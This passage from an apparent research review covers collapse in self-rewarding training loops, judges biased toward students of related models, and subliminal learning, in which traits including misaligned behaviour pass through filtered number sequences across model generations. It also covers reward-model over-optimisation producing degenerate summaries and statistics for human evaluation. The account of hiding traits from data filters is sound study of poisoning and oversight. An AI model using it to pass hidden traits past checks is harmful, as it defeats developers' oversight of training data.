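To predict the decline without an answer key, Wang, Li and colleagues fit a small language model to the text from one round and measure how much harder it finds the text from the next. If the fit is exact, this quantity is

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

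where $p_t$ is the distribution of the text in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy. The authors take a value near zero to mean that the new round adds little. It fell below their threshold, a tenth of its first value, between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked in all six methods.

$C_t$ can be zero even when the two rounds differ. If one round's text is spread evenly over four solutions and the next round's over only two of them, the KL term is $\log 2$ and the entropy falls by $\log 2$. $C_t$ is then zero even though half the solutions have disappeared. This fits the results above, in which $C_t$ stayed around zero while the number of distinct correct solutions fell by almost half. $C_t$ can therefore be used to detect a lack of new material, but not to distinguish a stable loop from one that is narrowing.

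Wang, Li and colleagues used the measure in two ways: to stop training when it stays low for two rounds, and to give more weight to unfamiliar samples within a round. They tested all four combinations. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 50.2% with neither, 52.5% with stopping alone, 51.3% with weighting alone and 53.6% with both. Stopping alone raised the average about twice as much as weighting alone. The interaction is $53.55-52.49-51.27+50.18=-0.03$ points, so the two effects are approximately additive here.

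### A collapse without a faulty judge

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, describes a similar pattern that mistaken majority votes could not have caused, because the reward came from running code against tests and no model judged the programs. Lin trained Qwen 2.5 7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. In one long run, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

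Lin then started new 20-step runs from three checkpoints of that run. The new run from the peak ended at 81%, the one from the decline at 77%, and the one from after the collapse at 0%. Lin concludes that the collapsed model could not recover. But the averages over the 20 steps were 27%, 31% and 24%, which suggests that the final readings depend heavily on chance. The run from the collapsed checkpoint also began at 41%. The restarts are much weaker evidence against recovery than the continued policies in Wolf's experiment, which had several seeds and a large test set.

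Lin chained ten runs of 20 steps, each starting where the last one ended. Averaged over five seeds, the 7B model finished at 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. The only other change was to a related setting for how often the algorithm reuses samples. Under both algorithms, the score fell by about 17 points from its peak within each run. GRPO helped because the chain kept more of its progress from one run to the next.

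Stopping each run soon after the point where the previous one had peaked, and starting the next from the peak checkpoint, raised REINFORCE to 22.2% over three seeds. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. In a shorter test with three chained runs, the model with the penalty finished the runs at 7%, 10% and 8%, and the model without it finished at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin attributes this to the penalty holding each new run close to an already damaged starting point. The same weakness would affect Wolf's continued policies.

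A correct reward does not guarantee stable training, so an experimenter who sees performance decline in a self-judging loop should run the same number of steps with an exact checker before concluding that the judge caused the decline.

### What the theoretical guarantees assume

In the same year, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offered what they call the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding, including protection against collapse. In their model of the process, nobody prompts the policy to judge. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal update is

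$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

so each round makes likely responses more likely. (The paper's objective prints the penalty as $\beta^{-1}$, but its loss uses $\beta$.)

Suppose every question has two possible answers and the model initially gives one of them a probability of 60%. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the odds, so the probability of the more likely answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96%, whether or not it is right. If that answer is right on 70% of questions, the accuracy of a single attempt rises from 54% to 68% in three rounds because the model becomes more consistent, but it can never exceed 70%. The share of questions solved within eight attempts falls from 99% to 78% because the model less often produces correct answers that it used to find occasionally.

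The main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure of its favourite after $T$ rounds. Writing $y_T^*$ for the final model's most likely response, it states that

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples per round and $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the initial model's probability for its favourite. The other two constants are assumptions about the whole process. In every round and on every prompt, the favourite must have a probability of at least $c$, and its lead over the runner-up, measured as a difference in log-probability, must be at least $\gamma$. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the ideal update.

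Fu and colleagues emphasise that $I_T$, the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model where a single round would fail. But the paper's definition of $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot be larger than $1/c$. $I_T$ is therefore never larger than $S$, even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the starting model's influence, which is proportional to $\log(c\kappa_0)$, gives zero or less. The bound still improves with more data, but it doesn't establish that many rounds do better than one.

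Even a repaired version would not conflict with the observed collapses, because the guarantee and the experiments concern different quantities under different conditions.

| | Fu and colleagues | Wang, Li and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The model's own probability for a response | Agreement with the model's most common answer | Passing tests |
| Questions | One fixed distribution | Written by a model that also changes | One fixed distribution |
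| Confidence and lead of the favourite | Assumed to stay above a minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Measure of success | Confidence in the favourite | Accuracy against known answers | Share of programs that pass |

The most important difference is how success is measured. The theorem redefines the favourite in each round and does not require it to be correct, so a model that moved from a correct answer to a wrong one and became certain of it would count as a success. Lin cites earlier work with a similar result, in which reasoning models learned to ignore the question and give one fixed reply after prolonged training on agreement with their own answers.

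The other assumptions explain why the ideal process levels off while real ones decline. An exact update never changes which answer is most likely, so accuracy in the invented case can level off but not fall. In the 15-round experiment, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose along with accuracy until round 4, and then both fell. Pure sharpening would have lowered that share from the start. Something must have made correct answers less likely on questions the model could previously solve. Possible causes include updates on one question that affected others, or unreliable labels on the new problems.

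Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a different guarantee. Their loop would settle at a stable reward model if small changes in the reward model always led to small changes in the policy's responses. They don't expect this condition to hold, because PPO can turn a slight change in the reward into a very different policy.

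## 2025–2026: tracing what one model passes to the next

GPT-4 helped select the example judgments that trained Wang's self-rewarding models, and GPT-4o later decided their win rates, so some of the models' gains may reflect traits that the evaluator rates highly. A model can also inherit traits that nobody checks for. Researchers have traced both kinds of inheritance by training a student model on data written by a teacher model. They either vary the teacher and the judge independently or compare the student with one whose teacher lacks the trait.

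### Judges related to the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study a judge's bias toward students of a related model. They distinguish three relationships between the teacher and the judge: the two are the same model, they belong to the same family (such as two versions of GPT), or one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used pretrained versions of both student models because instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's output. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged every pair of students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

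GPT-4o may prefer its own student because that student is better, so the design needs a second judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a 55.1% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The 18.3-point difference must come from the judges.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

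$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right)$$

In the example, the two averages are 45.95% and 54.05%. Each judge rates its own student 9.15 points above that student's average, which gives a score of 18.4%. Because the two students' win rates add to 100%, the formula simplifies to $g/(4A_{ij}A_{ji})$, where $g$ is the gap between the judges. For evenly matched students the score equals the gap, so a score of 18% means the judges differ by about 18 points. The table gives the average over both benchmarks.

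| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. Perhaps only Gemini strongly favours its own students. Three human annotators compared answers to 100 of the questions, and Gemini was the most biased judge relative to their choices, while Llama was the least. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may score answers similarly and overrate each other's students as much as their own, which would also give that pair a score near zero. The score measures only how much two judges differ, so human evaluation is needed to show how far either is from what people prefer.

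For the closer study of relatedness, Li and colleagues used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

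In the inheritance arms, the first Mistral student wrote the training data for a second one, and the judge's preferences persisted almost unchanged through both rounds of imitation. The low scores within families are harder to interpret because those arms also used different judges. The most distant pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both older and weaker models. A judge that chose at random would produce a score of zero, so a low score could result from a less discerning judge or a more distant one.

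The score depended heavily on the training method. In the arm closest to an AI-feedback pipeline, the large models only compared pairs of responses, and the students trained on those preferences with DPO. This arm scored 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated written answers. A single round of labels thus seems to transmit much less of a judge's taste than a set of written answers. Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect builds up over several rounds.

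Much of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' writing. However, a small trained classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so researchers can detect this kind of inheritance from the text.

### Traits that pass through numbers

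Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one model can pass traits to another through text that shows no visible sign of them. They called this subliminal learning and reported it in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026). Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the best-known case in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*. Cloud and colleagues used the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation, to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded outputs that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers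 with negative associations.

Fine-tuning on any numbers might shift a model's favourite animal, so the comparison needs a student whose teacher has no such trait. Gisler and colleagues used this control to test whether a trait can pass through natural language. Their teachers and students were all copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the teachers paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant.

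The neutral teacher was most useful when the sentences insulted dolphins. The dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still raised its student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The neutral teacher's student read paraphrases of the same insults and chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that merely reading about dolphins 10,000 times doesn't explain the 18.1-point increase. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between training runs.

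Using a student built on a different base model tests another explanation, that the numbers had a hidden meaning the filter missed. Any capable student should be able to learn such a meaning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trait passed in Cloud's experiments only when the teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched behaviour. The signal therefore seems to depend on the weights the two models share.

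Cloud and colleagues also proved that, from a shared starting point, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training loss. A simplified version shows why. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights from the shared starting point by a small vector $\delta$. On some unrelated prompt, its outputs change by $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to match those outputs, under squared error, moves by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between the two movements is

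$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the prompt's topic. If the student starts from a different base model, its $J$ is computed at different weights and the inequality no longer holds. The theorem covers only small steps and allows an overlap of zero, so it explains why transmission is possible but does not predict how strong it will be.

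Later evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. Gisler and colleagues cite a study that found such transfer through natural-language answers, although those answers still contained associations with the trait. Vo and colleagues cite another that found transfer between architectures through natural language. Its researchers suspect that using numbers prevented transfer in Cloud's attempts. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found substantially weaker transfer between models than within one model. Choosing a teacher from another family should therefore reduce the risk, but may not eliminate it.

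### Why filters miss the signal

Liu and colleagues explain how harmless-looking data can carry a preference. For each response $r$, they compare its probability under the biased system prompt with its probability under neutral ones. With a single neutral prompt, the average gap over the biased teacher's own responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_{\text{biased}}}\big[\log P_{\text{biased}}(r)-\log P_{\text{neutral}}(r)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{biased}}\,\|\,P_{\text{neutral}})\ge 0$$

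If the system prompt changes the teacher's outputs at all, each output carries, on average, some evidence of the prompt. As an invented example, suppose that loving owls raises the chance of a number starting with 7 from 10% to 11%, and that the numbers are independent. Each number then carries about 0.0005 nats of evidence, and a sequence of eight carries 0.004, far too little for anyone to notice. But 10,000 such sequences carry about 43 nats, or odds of more than a billion billion to one. The preference is in the frequencies, so checking items individually cannot find it. A researcher who had the teacher both with and without the prompt could easily detect the difference, but someone with only the data would not know which frequencies to expect.

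Liu and colleagues instead limited how far training could move the student along a direction associated with the trait. In one setting, this reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The method requires developers to know in advance which trait they want to block.

### Ten generations of one lineage

These experiments on subliminal learning all stop after one student. Vo and colleagues applied the generation-count design from research on model collapse to a single trait. They made generation 0 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs whose answers all named the owl. Generation 0 then wrote 30,000 continuations of random number sequences. They kept only the continuations made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and trained generation 1 on these, starting from a fresh copy of the original base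 model. Generation 1 then wrote the numbers used to train generation 2, and the process continued to generation 10 in three separate lineages.

Every student after generation 0 started from the same base weights and trained only on numbers. The trait could therefore reach a student only through those numbers, and later students had no more rounds of training than earlier ones.

To measure the trait, Vo and colleagues gave each model 20 new prompts that asked it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. Generation 0 mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in generation 1 and 21.1% in generation 10 (20%, 18% and 25% in the three lineages). The untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Because an answer can mention owls without preferring them, a human annotator checked 340 answers from the lineages and agreed with the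 keyword count on all of them.

The largest loss came at the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Each later step lost about 10% of the remaining rate on average. Ten generations are too few to show where the decline ends. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the results, one that falls to zero and would be at about 3% by generation 30, and one that levels off at 23%. The second fits slightly better, but such comparisons are unreliable because each generation depends on the previous one.

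Vo and colleagues also ran an untreated-parent control, which repeated the whole procedure without the owl training, so a plain copy of the base model wrote the first set of numbers. This control shows what training on numbers does when there is no trait to pass on. The base model alone is a weaker control because it has not trained on numbers. They stopped the control lineage after two generations, so it cannot rule out effects that might appear only after many rounds.

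### When activations and answers disagree

A model may retain a trait that its answers do not show. Vo and colleagues therefore added a second measurement, taken from the model's internal activations just before it begins to answer. Let $h(M,q)$ be the vector of activations of model $M$ at the last token of prompt $q$, in one chosen layer. For each lineage, they calculated how the other two lineages' owl-trained teachers differed from the base model on average, and scaled that direction to a unit vector $\hat v$. A model's score is its own movement along this direction:

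$$s(M,q)=\hat v^\top\big[h(M,q)-h(\text{base},q)\big]$$

Leaving out the lineage's own teacher prevents the score from reflecting quirks of that one training run. In the layer Vo and colleagues mainly used, generation 10 averaged a score of about 94, which was 57.5% of its teacher's score, although it mentioned owls only 21.1% as often as the teacher did. Scores in the untreated-parent lineage stayed between −1 and 1.

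The two measurements disagreed most when Vo and colleagues changed the system prompt. They had trained and tested every generation with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. The table shows the results for generation 10 under three prompts.

| System prompt during testing | Answers that mentioned owls | Prompts with a positive activation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 38 of 180 | 20 of 20 in each lineage |
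| Empty | 0 of 180 | 20 of 20 in each lineage |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 3 of 180 | 20 of 20 in each lineage |

The most likely explanation is that the students learned to favour owls only in the context they were trained in. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same dependence in a single-generation experiment. At one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves chose wolves 50.4% of the time with Qwen's default prompt but only 12.9% with an empty one. The researchers then switched the fine-tuned part of the model on and off at individual tokens. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen", which appears in the default prompt but not the empty one, preserved most of the effect for two other animals, while switching it off only there removed nearly all of it.

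In Vo's experiment, the activation score with the empty prompt was about 30% of its value under the default prompt, so the students still moved slightly towards the owl direction. That shift may have been too small to change an answer. The models also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability, so "owl" could become several times more likely and still never appear. Measuring the probability of "owl" directly would show whether the preference was absent or merely too weak to be sampled.

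A comparison direction built entirely from prompts about dolphins also gave positive scores, so a positive score does not prove that the direction represents owls. Vo and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. They added the difference between a generation 10 student and the base model to the activations of the untreated base as it wrote. The base then mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with the empty one. The same procedure with a student from the untreated-parent lineage produced no mentions of owls.

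This is strong evidence that the students' weights still contain the trait, but weaker evidence that the trait remains active under the empty prompt, because Vo and colleagues measured the difference under the default prompt. Adding that difference to the base bypasses whatever suppresses the trait when the default prompt is missing. A more direct test would add the difference measured under the empty prompt. The addition was also very large, at 93% of the typical size of the activations.

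### Chosen seeds, unequal data and low-rank training

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers with different random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The filter removed nearly all of two teachers' sequences, mostly because those teachers wrote text when asked for numbers. The researchers had specified one of the three main seeds in advance and chose the other two because so much of their teachers' data passed the filter. The rates of 55.6% and 21.1% therefore describe only these three lineages and do not estimate what an average teacher would pass on.

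The filter also determined how much data each student received. Cloud and colleagues had given every student 10,000 examples, whereas Vo and colleagues used every example that passed the filter, about 20,000 to 29,000 for the first students. They ran a fourth lineage from one of the teachers whose examples the filter had almost all removed, and its first student trained on only 444. The trait disappeared from its students' answers. To find out why, Vo and colleagues gave new students 444 examples from a successful teacher. These students mentioned owls 3.9% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on that teacher's full set and 2.5% for the base model on the same prompts. The small amount of data was enough to explain the failure. Differences in the amount of data may also have made the trait appear to fade more slowly in the main lineages than it would with equal training sets.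 This would happen if later generations broke the number format less often as the trait weakened, because their students would then have received more data.

All the lineages used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, to adjust them:

$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In LoRA, the rank $r$ limits how complex the adjustment can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Nief and colleagues found that transmission peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls, weakened above and below those ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. Vo and colleagues cite another study that also found the effect only with low-rank training but treats this as part of the mechanism. Cloud's strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose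 the method it uses, so those results cannot show whether the effect requires low-rank training.

Vo and colleagues used rank 16. When they raised the rank to 64 for both teacher and student, transmission almost vanished. But the rank-64 teacher wrote about owls in most of its number sequences, so the filter left only 4,467 examples. To separate the possible causes, they trained students of each rank on 4,467 examples from each teacher.

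| Source of the numbers | Rank 16 student | Rank 64 student |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 teacher | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Rank 64 teacher | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Changing the teacher had a much larger effect than changing the student's rank. The filter may have removed the sequences that the trait influenced most. The comparison uses few answers and only one teacher of each kind. Vo and colleagues also did not train all the weights in any lineage, so the larger question remains open.

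Counting only owls may also miss some of what passes between models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with the same base model and a preference for a particular animal, city or colour. They then measured how the probability of each of 30 possible answers changed. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher that favoured emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A lineage that no longer mentions owls might therefore have moved towards other birds.

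### Traits in ordinary text

Vo and colleagues name *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* as the closest experiment to theirs. In that study, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) also restarted from the base model at each generation, but the training text openly expressed the trait. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers for trait strength and coherence.

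Visible traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples per generation, bliss lasted for 20 generations without growing. Vo and colleagues compare this only loosely with the decline in their own lineages, because a judge's score for tone and a count of owls measure different things. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the loss came from passing the trait through numbers rather than from repetition itself.

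Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in generation 4 or later. This happened in 12 of 270 runs when the models trained on free-form documents. In the equivalent experiments with chat answers, amplification depended heavily on chance. The researchers repeated one run in which superstitious optimism had grown, keeping the same first model and changing only the later seeds, and none of ten repeats reproduced the growth. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats did. When they also retrained the first model, no repeat reproduced the growth. A researcher who ran only one lineage could easily have mistaken such a run for a general tendency.

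The exception was DPO without restarts. In each generation, the latest model wrote the preferred responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones, to imitate users who always like the newest version best. Traits often became extreme when each model continued from its predecessor's weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model. Every generation pushes the policy away from the original model's responses, and without restarts those pushes add up.

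Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Their comparison supports that advice, but the continuing models also received more total training than the restarted ones, the same confound as in Wolf's experiments. An arm that restarted each time and then trained for as many steps as the continuing model would separate the effect of building on earlier rounds from the effect of more training. Continued DPO was the only arm in which a trait could grow strong while the model still seemed to work. Amplified models from the other arms tended to lose coherence, and one answered almost entirely in emojis. The continued DPO models kept fairly high coherence scores, although their sentences became much shorter.

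## Human evaluation kept outside the loop, from 2020 to 2026

Most experiments on repeated feedback use a model, a program or an answer key to score the final policies, and few use people. But a policy that has only learned to satisfy its judge can look just like one that has improved until someone reads its answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed the value of a human check by training policies increasingly hard against one reward model and asking people to judge the results.

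### A reward model that people stopped agreeing with

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy that imitated the summaries people had written of their own posts. They trained a reward model of the same size on human comparisons, then ran PPO against it many times, with a different KL penalty strength each time. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

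Light optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell while the predicted preference did not, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. The paper plots the turning point but does not give its value. The policies in the main results were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, while the most heavily trained policy in this experiment was about 250 nats away. That policy used one template for almost every summary, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by three question marks and a misspelt plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the gist of each post.

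The same check can compare two scoring rules. Stiennon and colleagues selected the best of up to 2,048 summaries using either a reward model or ROUGE, a word-overlap score. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later replaced the human labellers with a gold reward model.

### What keeps an evaluation held out

A held-out evaluation is easy to compromise. Stiennon and colleagues used 1,913 posts to choose between models during development and excluded those posts from the final evaluation. But the project's own labellers rated the final models, and the team trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. Once ratings have been used in training, they are no longer an independent measure of later models.

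Separate raters are necessary because a policy can learn the habits of particular people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), an earlier OpenAI project, trained a summariser on 60,000 comparisons. The summariser copied whole sentences from the text, and labellers rated it very highly, possibly because they relied on simple rules of thumb. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers closely. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This agreement can't show that outside readers share the researchers' taste.

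Raters also should not know which arm produced a response, and the order of the two responses should be random. If the new model's response always appeared first, and raters chose the first response without thinking in one comparison out of ten, the new model would win 55% of the time against an equally good model.

Using the ratings to pick a checkpoint causes a similar error. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has about 780 ratings of its own, the highest measured win rate will be nearly 3 points above the true one on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with a judge or a separate set of human ratings, then collecting new ratings for the final measurement.

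A study of several generations must also keep the prompts, instructions, rating scale and rival model the same. Bai and colleagues' comparison of human and AI harm labels shows why this matters, since Anthropic changed its instructions after collecting the human labels and before evaluating the models.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose people compare two models directly, and the new one truly wins 55% of the time. To distinguish this from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and to succeed in 80% of such studies, researchers need

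$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference between the models roughly quadruples the number. Comparing two arms through a common rival is also more expensive than comparing them directly, because both win rates have sampling error.

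| What the study has to detect | Total comparisons |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison, 60% against 50% | 190 |
| Direct comparison, 55% against 50% | 780 |
| Direct comparison, 52% against 50% | 4,900 |
| Two arms against a common rival, 55% and 50% | 3,100 |
| Interaction of 5 points among four arms, each against a common rival | 12,600 |

The 52% row matches the result Lee and colleagues reported for AI labels against human labels in helpful dialogue, so such a tie provides little evidence about small differences.

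Comparing three arms with a control at each of five generations gives 15 contrasts and takes 11,700 comparisons. Comparing every pair of the four arms instead gives 30 contrasts and takes 23,400 comparisons. When every pair is compared, the number of contrasts grows in proportion to the number of generations and roughly with the square of the number of arms.

Testing more contrasts also produces more false positives. If none of the 15 differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 54%. Dividing the 5% significance level by 15 corrects for this but requires about 1,420 comparisons per contrast, or 21,300 in all. Researchers can reduce the total by choosing the three contrasts at the last generation as the main test before seeing any ratings. These need about 2,300 comparisons in all without the correction, and smaller samples from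 earlier generations can show the general trend.

The calculation assumes that comparisons are independent, but three people's ratings of the same pair do not provide three times the information of one rating. Stiennon's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.46 between two people's choices if both responses win equally often. With three raters per pair, the study would need about 1,500 ratings to match 780 ratings of different pairs. Using a new prompt for each rating is therefore usually better.

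### Adding a judge's labels to a human sample

A model judge can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but its labels may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small human sample with a large set of model predictions to remove the bias. It applies to evaluation the same subtraction that Xia's correction uses for training labels.

Let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers the new model's response and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. People and the judge both label $n$ pairs, and the judge alone labels another $N$. The estimated win rate is

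$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

where each bar denotes an average over the set of pairs named in the subscript. The original method sets $\lambda=1$, and later versions tune it. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of pairs, the bracket averages zero however biased the judge is. It therefore leaves the expected result unchanged for any fixed $\lambda$. What it does is correct for luck in the human sample: if the judge likes the new model more on the $n$ pairs than on the $N$, those pairs were probably favourable to it.

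In an invented example, people and an AI judge label the same 200 pairs and disagree on 44. People prefer the new model in 54% of these pairs, and the judge prefers it in 63%. On 5,000 other pairs, the judge prefers it in 61%.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 54.0% | 3.5 points |
| Judge only | 61.0% | 0.7 points |
| Combined, $\lambda=1$ | 52.0% | 3.3 points |
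| Combined, $\lambda=0.56$ | 52.9% | 2.9 points |

The judge alone gives the most precise answer, but it overrates the new model by about 9 points. The tuned combination is as precise as about 286 human ratings. With the best $\lambda$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the human verdicts and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. When judge labels are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is therefore about $\rho^2$. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose this saving as a measure of how useful an automatic metric is.

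A judge that often agrees with people may still save few human ratings. If each response wins about half the time and the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs, their verdicts have correlation $\rho=2a-1$. The 78% agreement that Lee and colleagues measured for their large labeller would save about 31% of human ratings, and the 62.7% for their small one about 6%. The untuned method can even do worse than human ratings alone. According to *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025), it improves on them only if the judge's errors vary less than the human verdicts do. For evenly matched responses, that requires agreement above 75%.

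Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the tuned method on six collections of machine translations that people had already scored. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translated passages with human scores and 800 without, and checked the estimates against the full set. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

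They found that comparing systems on the same inputs was almost always more precise than using different inputs for each. With different inputs, the variance of the human-only estimate was 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the collection. They also found that, in simulations with small human samples, the standard test produced too many false positives because it had to estimate the correlation from the same few ratings. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each difference to see what chance alone would produce, was more reliable.

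The possible saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it judges. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the judge would do so with probability $q$. The judge marks the model's answer correct if it matches its own. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, then

$$\rho^2=\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq},\qquad\text{which for } q=p \text{ becomes}\qquad \frac{p}{1+p}<\frac12$$

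With both at 80%, the judge saves 44% of the human labels, and any shared mistakes would reduce the saving. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), cited by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, find that a judge only as capable as the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels. This limit is especially relevant to self-judging loops.

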